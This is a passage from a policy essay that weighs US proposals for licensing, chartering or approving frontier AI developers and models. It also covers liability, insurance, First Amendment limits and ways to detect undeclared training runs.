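The bill does not require developers to hold a licence. Large developers only have to register, on much the same form as in New York, and pay a fee. As in Illinois, their yearly auditors must have demonstrated competence. The bill's entry test for auditors is fairly complete, but it does not apply to the companies that train the models.

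The case for this arrangement is that an official can assess a few verifiers more easily than every developer, and specialists can update their methods faster than Congress can amend a law. The Foundation for American Innovation likes the bill because it uses the specialists' expertise and competition, while the Department of Commerce sets the licensing criteria and steps in only when a catastrophe is imminent. According to Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the official would have to write the licensing rules and two other sets of regulations within 180 days.

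But the bill's standard is difficult to apply, because verifiers must judge whether a developer has reduced a model's risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh the risk that remains. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. The people who would suffer the damage might reasonably object to that calculation, and nobody can measure the 1% chance.

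A licensed verifier would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. This immunity may be necessary to persuade anyone to do the job, but it leaves the threat of losing the licence as the main pressure to do it well. The developer would also choose its own verifier, although the official would write rules on conflicts of interest.

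The largest developers don't have to hire a verifier until a year after the official has licensed one that can take on a client. If no organisation qualifies, they carry on without one. Smaller developers are exempt, so the sample lab would not need a verifier until it reached the bill's top tier. A law requiring an earlier examination of the lab could reuse much of the verifiers' application form, which already covers staff, methods and a plan for correcting failures. It would have to add questions about security, money and who can stop the machines.

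## Choosing between registration, licence, charter and release approval

An examination like the one the sample lab failed has no effect until a law attaches a consequence to the result. The main legal forms differ in when an official could step in. Under registration, the official never could. A licence to train would let the official stop the lab before its first run on February 1, 2027. A charter is a licence for the organisation to operate at all, so refusing one would stop the lab before it rented any chips. Under release approval, the official could not step in until January 2028, when the lab wants to sell its second model. By then, its first model would have been stored for nine months in a datacentre from which the examiner's dummy file disappeared over a weekend.

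### How licensing moved from the company to the model

Sam Altman came close to proposing an entry test in May 2023. He told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. An "effort" could include a project that has not finished anything. Nine days later Microsoft published *Governing AI* (2023), which proposed one licence for developers of highly capable models and another for the datacentres that ran those models. The developers would also have to announce large training runs in advance.

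Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, testified that July. He wanted a regulatory agency, a compulsory off switch for systems that copied themselves or broke into other computers, and a duty to withdraw systems that violated the rules. The duty to withdraw would have applied only after release, so it would have punished incompetent developers without screening them beforehand.

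All three have since shifted, in different directions. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership. He then backed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, and he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have now called for standards to keep people in control, as Hashim and colleagues reported. Microsoft's position is less clear, because Satya Nadella praised the idea of a FINRA-style watchdog in July but declined to sign the White House accord in September. Russell has become blunter, and in December he compared the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette in comments to AP.

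Proposals in Congress followed a similar path. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models would need a licence from an independent body. Their 2025 bill was narrower and applied the check to the product instead of the company. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a testing programme at the Department of Energy that a system would have to satisfy before its developer could sell it across state lines.

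CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* attributes the retreat from licensing to Washington's growing worry about overregulation. There was also a practical reason. Developers had started to test their models for dangerous abilities, so officials could ask for the results, but nobody had worked out how to examine a company that had no model.

### What Congress has in front of it

Only one of the 2026 proposals, the National AI Charter Act, would examine an organisation before it starts. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, released it on October 1 as a framework, without bill text. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), every AI company would need a charter, renewed every ten years. A new National AI Charter Authority would decide on companies worth less than $1 billion, and Congress would decide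 on the rest.

Some of the conditions resemble the draft test's criteria. Each company would have a technical safety specialist on its board and an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Federal inspectors could directly order an emergency shutdown. That power would have helped at the sample lab, where it took seven hours to reach the chief executive on a Saturday night.

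Many of the other conditions have little to do with whether a company can handle a powerful system. The company would have to give board seats to a union representative and a public-interest advocate, stay out of search and social media, and own either AI systems or AI infrastructure but not both. A careless lab could meet all of these conditions, even if they are desirable for other reasons. The framework also doesn't define "AI company", so it is not yet clear whether a bank that trains its own fraud detector would need a charter.

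The sample lab has raised $2 billion, so its case would go to Congress. The Economist counted 29 new labs in two years. If half of them were worth $1 billion, Congress would have to decide on a charter about every seven weeks, on top of those for the established companies. Congress has no examiners, and a vote on xAI would probably depend on what members thought of Elon Musk. State legislatures chartered banks in a similar way in the early nineteenth century, one at a time by special act. Accusations of favouritism and bribery helped persuade Michigan and New York to let any group that met fixed conditions open a bank. Jayapal's authority for smaller companies is closer to that later system, and it would make more sense to send the large companies to it too.

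The clearest example of release approval is the MONITOR Act, which Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced in the Senate on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime, but it would license models rather than developers. Independent verifiers would test advanced models, and a developer could not release one without approval. A company like Safe Superintelligence, which plans to release nothing before superintelligence, could work for years without needing approval.

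The SAFE AI Act would apply somewhat earlier. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on November 19 and then a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before staff could use it internally, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Maloy argues, in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that companies should show they have done their homework before a system goes into wide use. They could still start developing a system without showing this.

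The draft contains one power that could affect training itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing body, could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' abilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. It could also require a minimum of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. A regulator could presumably use a limit on inputs to hold back a weak developer, but the clause concerns speed and includes no test of the developer's competence.

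Most of the draft would take effect 18 months after enactment, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. If the president signed it on July 1, 2027, most of it would take effect in January 2029, a year after the sample lab's second release. If efficiency rose sixfold each year, the compute needed for a given result would fall by a factor of about 15 over those 18 months.

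The FRONTIER Act combines registration with a power to stop. Lori Trahan's revised version, which would set no binding federal safety standards, so far exists only as a summary. Broadband Breakfast reported on November 26 that no bill text had been released. Trahan is still talking to Jay Obernolte, her Republican partner on the July bill, who has not joined the new one.

The July bill's emergency power is the most fully drafted one available. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have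 to justify the order, and could then go to court. A developer that disobeyed an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

This power covers even the smallest frontier developers, so it could stop the sample lab's second run. But incompetence alone doesn't justify an order. A lab with terrible security and a harmless model poses no imminent catastrophe, and by the time its model is dangerous enough for an order, a thief may already have a copy. The July text would also make this power the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. If the Commerce Department had justified June's export order against Anthropic on those grounds, it could not issue another such order on the same grounds.

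The AI Kill Switch Act, which has been in the House Homeland Security Committee since July, would apply to the lab even later because of its revenue condition. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Act also covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing, whereas the Hugging Face breach began inside a test.

#### Amodei's outline and the proposal to ban superintelligence

Anthropic has backed two quite different plans within six weeks. In October, Politico published a draft bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that evaluators could have certified themselves under it, without a licence or any standards to meet. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have owed no deference to the department or the evaluators. The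 court would have had to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft left out the harm of allowing the model. Anthropic's head of federal affairs promised to revise the part that displaced state laws.

The November plan, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is much stronger. It proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and control of the overall pace. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details. A company would assess alignment, monitoring and security each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of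 control and national security, and regulators could block a release, internal use or the training itself. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, except for safety work. Regulators would block models whose abilities had passed a threshold without matching improvements in safety, rather than cap compute. Amodei suggests no figures for the thresholds.

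Apart from the charter, Amodei's proposal comes closest to an entry test. Security and monitoring are properties of the organisation more than of any model, and a regulator who could block a first training run over them could have kept the sample lab out until it fixed them. However, Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, not smaller ones. If a company becomes a frontier company by training a frontier model, the law might not cover its first such run. California's wording avoids this gap.

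The company would also write its own assessment. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the requirement but doubts that any wording would stop xAI or Meta from gaming it. He adds that Anthropic wrote one document to comply with SB 53 and keeps another as its real policy. He also complains that embedded evaluators have had less access than employees because the labs have trade secrets to protect. These criticisms are fair, and they are a reason to rely on drills because they apply equally to the paperwork in any entry test.

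The plan has no sponsor, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported an unfavourable reception outside Anthropic. According to Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI liked the essay but predicted that the company would keep opposing strong bills. The October draft was the only federal bill that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted. Bullock suggested that someone test his prediction by writing the bill the essay describes and asking whether Anthropic supports it.

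Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. Both measures would apply to all developers, qualified or not. The ban would make an entry test pointless for superintelligence, but Congress would still have to decide who may resume other work when the pause ends, and a test is one way to decide.

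If each proposal were already in force, it would affect the sample lab as follows:

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Earliest point at which it could stop the lab | What officials would judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Charter Act | Framework, no bill text | Before it operates | The company |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced | At once, along with everyone else | Whether the work is forbidden |
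| Amodei's outline | Essay, no bill | Before training, if the lab counts as a frontier company | The risks of the new model, including security |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Introduced; Trahan has published a summary of a revision | During the second run | Whether catastrophe is imminent |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | After training, before internal use | The model |
| MONITOR Act | Announced on December 3 | At release in January 2028 | The model |
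| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | After a year with $500 million in revenue from the system | An incident |

None of these proposals will pass soon in its present form. Bills that Congress has not passed when the session ends on January 3, 2027 will expire, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their seats at 259 or more in the House and 56 or more in the Senate. Democrats would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster and, if Trump vetoed a bill, about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him. Republican co-sponsors such as Maloy therefore have more influence than their numbers suggest, and a charter that requires union seats on company boards is very unlikely to become law before 2029.

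### Whether a licence protects the companies that already have one

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, raised the standard objection to licensing in *The Three Challenges of AI Regulation* (2023), which the Brookings Institution published a month after Altman's testimony. He warned that licensing tends to strengthen dominant companies. The companies asking for it in 2023 were those best able to afford it. David Sacks made the same charge in 2026 when he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped regulation for its own benefit.

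The banking evidence gives the objection some support. How much force it has against an AI entry test depends on how rich the newcomers are, because compliance has a large fixed cost. Take the ten extra staff that the sample lab needs, at $10 million a year:

| Organisation | Yearly spending | Share that goes on ten compliance staff |
|---|---|---|
| Developer at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's top tier | $3.3 billion | 0.3% |
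| Sample lab, spending $2 billion over three years | $667 million | 1.5% |
| University group with a $5 million grant for one year | $5 million | 200% |

The lab pays five times as large a share as the giant does, which is unfair but affordable. The university group could not pay. So the objection is strong against a test that covers everyone, but fairly weak against one that covers only labs with hundreds of millions to spend.

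Delay may cost a newcomer more than the extra staff. If the sample lab has already leased its chips, a six-month delay to fix its security would cost about $480,000 a day in rent, or $88 million in total. That is more than eight times the yearly cost of the extra staff. A licensing law could remove most of this cost by letting a lab apply before it signs a lease and by setting a deadline for the decision, as the bank regulators do.

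Legislators usually answer the objection by exempting small developers, as the FRONTIER Act's tiers do. Such exemptions work well in a law about conduct but are a problem in an entry test, which is meant to examine newcomers. The test could still exempt poor newcomers, but exempting every company without revenue would leave few newcomers to examine.

Public testing facilities are a better answer, because they lower the fixed cost without exempting anyone. Under Jayapal's framework, developers would have to prove the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities, and charter fees would fund the authority that manages the testing. A startup would then not have to build a secure test environment, which OpenAI and Anthropic both got wrong in 2026. Fees would have to rise with a company's size, or smaller companies would pay for facilities that mostly served large ones.

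Defenders of the current proposals can also point to what established companies would lose. Jayapal would make Google, Amazon and Microsoft choose between their datacentres and their models, while the sample lab rents its chips and would have no datacentres to sell. Amodei's waiting period would apply to any company with a much more capable model, which it could not use for 60 to 90 days while its competitors caught up. It is hard to see that as a scheme to keep out competitors, even if Anthropic would gain in other ways from rules it helped write.

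The October draft suggests that regulatory capture may take a different form from the one Sacks and Wheeler describe. The draft would have put almost no obstacle in a newcomer's way, but it would have protected Anthropic from regulators by making federal blocking orders difficult and preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have a related worry about the November plan, which applies equally to a pass in an entry test. They argue that case-by-case approval could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be.

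### Whether officials could run any of these schemes

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere assessed disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as ways to regulate AI. They found two recurring faults in the proposals of the time. A rule may not match the harm that prompted it, and a rule that serves one value may damage another. In regulating entry into AGI development, safety and open competition could conflict in this way.

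They also asked whether government could carry out the four schemes, which all have three practical requirements. Somebody has to coordinate and enforce the rules. The scope has to stay narrow, although "AI" describes a lot of ordinary software. Officials need standards and measurements, on which experts have not agreed. Registration is the easiest for officials because they don't have to judge anything, but it depends on someone else to use the information. Auditing needs a benchmark. The lack of agreed standards affects licensing most, because officials who refuse somebody permission to work need a reason that will stand up in court.

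The drills in the draft test do not need such standards, because anyone can see whether a file left the building. But passing the drills would not show that a lab could control an AGI, so they do not avoid the mismatch.

An entry test looks easier to staff than release approval. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a blueprint for evaluating models before release, observes that such a requirement binds only as far as CAISI has the people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that, with roughly five frontier labs, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. An entry test would have more applicants but would examine each one less often. If 15 labs applied each year and each examination took four people six weeks, the authority would need about eight full-time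 examiners, and the hard part would be finding people who are good enough and paying them enough to stay.

### Why the First Amendment matters to the choice

An American licensing law also has to be constitutional. A prior restraint is a government order or permit system that stops people from publishing before a court has found the publication unlawful. Courts presume that prior restraints violate the First Amendment. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a federal judge blocked a magazine article about hydrogen bomb design, but the government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material.

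Computer code can count as speech. In the 1990s, export rules required Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the requirement was a prior restraint, largely because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the ruling never became binding precedent. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

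Nobody knows how far this extends to AI models. A developer would argue that model weights are a kind of code and that a chatbot's answers are speech. The government would reply that no person writes the weights or can read them. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, said she was not prepared at that stage to treat the company's chatbot output as speech.

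*Governing AI R&D* (2025), by Alex Mark and Aaron Scher, examines how lawmakers might prepare for these challenges. It considers the First Amendment, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law, and concludes that effective regulation is possible if lawmakers draft it carefully enough to withstand litigation.

First, a rule is easier to defend in court if it regulates conduct. Since United States v. O'Brien, a 1968 case about a burnt draft card, courts have let the government restrict conduct that has an expressive side if the restriction serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and goes no further than it needs to. Running 10,000 chips for 58 days looks like conduct, and the danger of a stolen or uncontrolled model is unrelated to anyone's opinions. Publishing an open-weight model is closer to Bernstein's case. A rule that researchers need approval before they publish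 a paper about training methods would face the full presumption against prior restraint.

This favours an early check over a late one, at least for open-weight developers. It also does not address the pooling of tricks that worried Yudkowsky in 2008. The Constitution protects sharing those tricks more strongly than building anything with them.

The burden of proof is another difficulty. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that censored films, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and prove there that the film was unprotected. An entry test would need to put the burden on the applicant instead, as the nuclear regulator did with Oklo. Courts would probably allow that if the test did not depend on the content of speech. In a 2002 case about permits for events in Chicago's parks, the Supreme Court held that a permit system that does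 not depend on what people say does not need all of the *Freedman* safeguards, though it still needs clear criteria and effective court review.

A test of staff, security and the power to halt work would fit that description. A release rule that depended on what a model might tell its users would be harder to fit, and should include the FRONTIER Act's short deadlines and its burden on the Secretary. Jayapal's proposal for a vote in Congress has the weakest position, because a legislature that can refuse a charter for any reason has the kind of unlimited discretion that courts have struck down in permit systems for newspaper racks.

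In 2024, courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. So if Congress wants the Commerce Department to be able to refuse permission to train, it should say so explicitly in the statute.

### Liability and insurance instead of a licence

The government might not need to examine anybody if a careless lab could expect to pay for the harm it caused, because the lab's investors would have their own reasons to check its precautions. The SAFE AI Act would strengthen this incentive by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Amodei wants liability to continue alongside regulation and would not let companies use compliance as a defence. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he wants companies held responsible for harm "when they fail to exercise reasonable care", but he rejects the view that liability is enough by itself.

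He is right about that, because a company can lose only what it has. Suppose the sample lab still has its $2 billion and built the model in the earlier example, which has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The lab's expected liability is at most 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million.

Fear of lawsuits therefore gives the lab a reason to spend up to $20 million on removing a risk that costs everyone else $10 billion. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay for all the harm it causes. The incentive is even weaker for a lab that has spent most of its money, since it has almost nothing left to lose when its model is most capable. The incentive works much better for accidents of ordinary size. If a model breaks into another company's servers and causes $50 million in damage, the sample lab can pay in full, and the loss is large enough to matter to it.

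*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes extending liability further. Developers would be strictly liable, so victims would not need to prove carelessness, and courts could award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. A lab would then pay for the larger risk after a near miss, while the lab still exists. Under this rule, the Hugging Face breach might have cost OpenAI far more than the repairs. However, a jury would have to estimate how close the accident came to disaster, which could be difficult given that ten specialists could barely agree on which of two research proposals was better.

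Weil would also require insurance, which could come close to an entry test because a lab that no insurer would cover could not start. If the sample lab had to carry $10 billion of cover before it trained anything, an insurer that put the risk of a total loss at 1% would charge at least $100 million. Better security and monitoring that cut the risk to 0.1% would reduce the fair price to $10 million. The lab would then have a financial incentive of up to $90 million to improve, compared with $20 million from the threat of lawsuits alone. An insurer would also send someone to check the lab.

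Insurance has worked as a check on other dangerous machines. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected boilers as a condition of insuring them. It could learn which precautions mattered because boilers exploded often. Insurers of AGI projects would have no such record, because disasters would be too rare. Their prices would be guesses, and an insurer might guess low to win business. A mistaken price would also hurt the insurer less than the public, because the insurer's losses would be capped at $10 billion.

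Many insurers would rather not cover AI risks than guess at them. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI risks. If all insurers did the same, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban that Congress had not voted for.

The nuclear industry overcame a similar refusal with government help. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a reactor operator must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country contributes, which brings the total to about $16 billion, and the act limits the industry's liability beyond that. A similar pool would give AI companies a direct interest in one another's safety. OpenAI would want to know about the sample lab's missing night shift if it had to help pay for a resulting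 accident. But it would also have a respectable reason to oppose every new member, so the pool would again let incumbents keep out newcomers unless an independent body decided who could join.

The risk is insurable only if liability is limited, which leaves the public to bear losses above the limit. A pool of $16 billion would cover less than 2% of a $1 trillion disaster, and after human extinction no payment could be made or claimed. Insurance could still improve a lab's everyday security, where losses are frequent and small enough to price, and the insurer's inspector would ask much the same questions as a licensing authority.

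Congress would have to decide who checks that a lab has insurance on the first day of training, because a legal requirement doesn't guarantee compliance. States require drivers to carry insurance, but roughly one in seven American drivers has none.

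## Dealing with projects that never apply

An authority can apply an entry test only to projects it knows about. The sample lab would probably apply, since it wants customers and has told its investors what it is building. But its founders could instead decide that they can't wait six months, describe the company as a maker of office software, and start training on February 1, 2027. They wouldn't face the penalties in the pending bills until somebody noticed what they were doing.

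### How many chips a hidden project needs

Who could notice depends mostly on the size of the training run. Take Nvidia's GB200, a current chip. The figures in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* imply that each one has a top speed of about 5.4×10^15 operations a second and draws 2.7 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. If training achieves 30% of the top speed, a run of C operations over 90 days (7.8 million seconds) needs this many chips:

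C ÷ (5.4×10^15 × 0.3 × 7.8×10^6).

The purchase prices below assume $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server.

| Training run | Chips | Price | Power | Sites that draw as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 7,900 | $400 million | 21 megawatts | Some of the 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts |
| 10^25 operations | 790 | $40 million | 2.1 megawatts | Probably thousands of data centres |
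| 10^24 operations | 79 | $4 million | 0.2 megawatts | Most of the 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and many large hospitals, hotels and cold stores |

The sample lab's chips are slower, so it would need about 60% more of them. The worldwide data centre counts come from a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites as a likely undercount.

Only the run of 10^26 operations would use enough electricity to stand out, and only if it had its own building. If it shared one of the largest AI data centres, it would take up about 7% of it. The run of 10^25 would look like any medium-sized business from outside, but a chip seller or cloud company would know its operator as a large customer. The run of 10^24 would not stand out to anyone.

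### Chip sales and cloud accounts

No American law requires sellers to report domestic sales of AI chips. Exports face more rules, especially since the Commerce Department's export office introduced a new one on November 19, 2026. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if a monthly report lists each transaction's parties, their ultimate parents, the destination and the number of chips. Similar reports on domestic sales would reveal most projects that bought enough chips for 10^25 operations.

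Proposals in Congress concentrate on where exported chips end up. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify their location, and Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers want to attach language from it to the annual defence bill. Nvidia has started to require such checks from some overseas cloud providers. But a location check can show only that a chip is in Johor, for example, not what it is computing. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes that developers account for all the computation they use, with hard caps that governments would enforce partly through security features in the chips. These measures could expose a hidden run directly, but the millions of chips already in use would lack the features.

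Most newcomers rent chips, so cloud companies know more about them than chip sellers do. The November rule also requires a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. At 30% of top speed, those chips could perform 3.5×10^24 operations in 90 days, so a domestic rule with the same threshold would cover runs of 10^25 operations but not runs of 10^24.

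The exporter must find out how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre can't or won't explain, the government presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). These checks look for Chinese ownership or control, so the sample lab would pass them. A cloud company that has to ask who owns a customer could also ask whether the customer has passed an entry test, but no law requires it to. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs, but this would not have covered a lab in San Francisco.

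In a colocation centre, the operator provides the building, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own machines. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) said that such operators may not know who ultimately uses the computing power.

### Power, permits and people

Malaysia plans to track data centres more closely than most countries do. Its proposed law, due in parliament in 2027, would make operators disclose their electricity use and how many chips subject to American export controls they import. Comparing the two figures could expose a site that imported 10,000 chips but uses hardly any power. However, Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* explains that electricity use can't give an accurate count of chips. Excluding cooling, seven megawatts could run 10,000 H100s or 7,000 of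 the faster B200s at their rated power, and chips often draw less than their rating.

Permits and satellite images can also fail to reveal a project. Epoch AI uses them to map large American data centres, but 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that its map can miss sites below 100 megawatts. A training run of 10^26 operations needs only a fifth of that power. Even a perfect map of a site may not show who rents it.

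Employees know what their company is training, however small the run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblowers, leaks and interviews as highly feasible sources that inspectors could be using within a year. If each of the sample lab's 40 staff had an independent 5% chance of reporting a hidden run, the chance that at least one would report it is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%. For a team of five it is 23%. Both figures are probably too high, because people who join a secretive lab tend to share its views, so their chances of reporting aren't independent.

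California's protections for AI whistleblowers start at 10^26 operations, so an engineer who reported the sample lab's first run would have to rely on general employment law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect AI workers across the country. Congress could also reward whistleblowers, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does by paying them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases.

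Hiring is a weaker clue to an undeclared project, but it can appear before the project rents any chips. An employer that sponsors a foreign engineer for an H-1B visa must file the job title, wage and workplace with the Labor Department, which publishes the data. Ten filings for specialists in large-scale training would be odd for a maker of office software. Such filings could reveal a team of a few dozen, though plenty of harmless companies hire the same kinds of specialists. None of the main federal bills on frontier AI would use hiring to find undeclared projects.

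### Training over many sites

All these checks work best when a project keeps its chips in one place, but projects no longer have to do that. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters on about 3,000 chips in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, at more than 96% of the speed it achieved in a single data centre. Google researchers described a looser method in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Groups of chips train separate copies of a model and send their changes to a central program, which merges them without waiting for slow or broken groups. The resulting models did about as well as conventionally trained ones. Google's aim was to keep training going through hardware failures. It simulated up to 2.4 million chips, but its real experiments used only thousands.

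With methods like these, a 21-megawatt project could be split into ten projects of about 2 megawatts each, none of which would attract attention. The November rule addresses this by counting linked data centres as one, but an authority still has to find out that they are linked. The best evidence may be that one company pays the rent for all of them.

Volunteers and small companies have also trained models over the ordinary internet. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token, a word or piece of a word, which gives the compute for the two most notable runs of 2026:

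| Run | Who took part | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B, March | Anyone with at least eight B200 chips | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B, July | 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer chips | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6×10^22 |

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe their training run in *Covenant-72B* as the largest of its kind. Participants compressed their updates 146-fold so that home-grade internet connections could carry them. The model scored 67.1% on a common test of general knowledge, slightly better than a Meta model of similar size from 2023. *Agora* (2026) reports that the Pluralis-8B run took 40 days and achieved 63% as much training as a conventional cluster would have with the same computing power.

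*How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (Epoch AI, 2025) forecasts that decentralized runs are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. The largest had used about a thousandth of the compute of leading models. But an entry test would probably have a fixed compute threshold, which decentralized runs could reach much sooner. Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest runs had been growing about 20-fold a year. If that growth continued from Covenant-72B, they would pass 10^25 operations in spring 2027 and 10^26 around the end of that year. The growth could easily stall, because somebody has to supply the chips, and the method loses efficiency as more participants join.

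An authority could find these projects, because they have to advertise for participants, but it would struggle to decide whom to examine. Nobody in the Pluralis run ever held the whole model, so there would be no single lab to break into and no one person who could halt every machine. The authority could examine the company that coordinates the run, but that would help little if the software ran without a coordinator.

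Further training of open-weight models is even harder to detect, because a team could significantly improve a model with 79 chips in 90 days. Unless a whistleblower came forward, the authority would probably first learn of the project when the team released its model or something went wrong.

### The Megaspeed affair

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, suggests that finding a suspicious buyer may be easier than deciding how to respond. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* cites trade records, reviewed by Bloomberg, showing that Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment. At $50,000 per chip, that would be 92,000 chips, enough for four simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations even if every chip were an H100.

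Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* gives the official chronology. American authorities began investigating the company in 2024. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal no-sell list the next month. The department waited until November 23, 2026 to add Megaspeed to its Entity List. It added six other companies at the same time. Companies on the list need a licence to buy American technology, and they usually can't get one.

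Investigators suspect that Megaspeed diverted chips to China, but nobody has proved it. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation but has brought no charges, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Megaspeed has a subsidiary in Malaysia. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports that, according to the country's trade minister, Malaysia had received no evidence by November 18 that data-centre tenants had illegally re-exported chips. American officials also suspect Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, of working for Chinese intelligence. China calls the allegation groundless, and no court has ruled on it.

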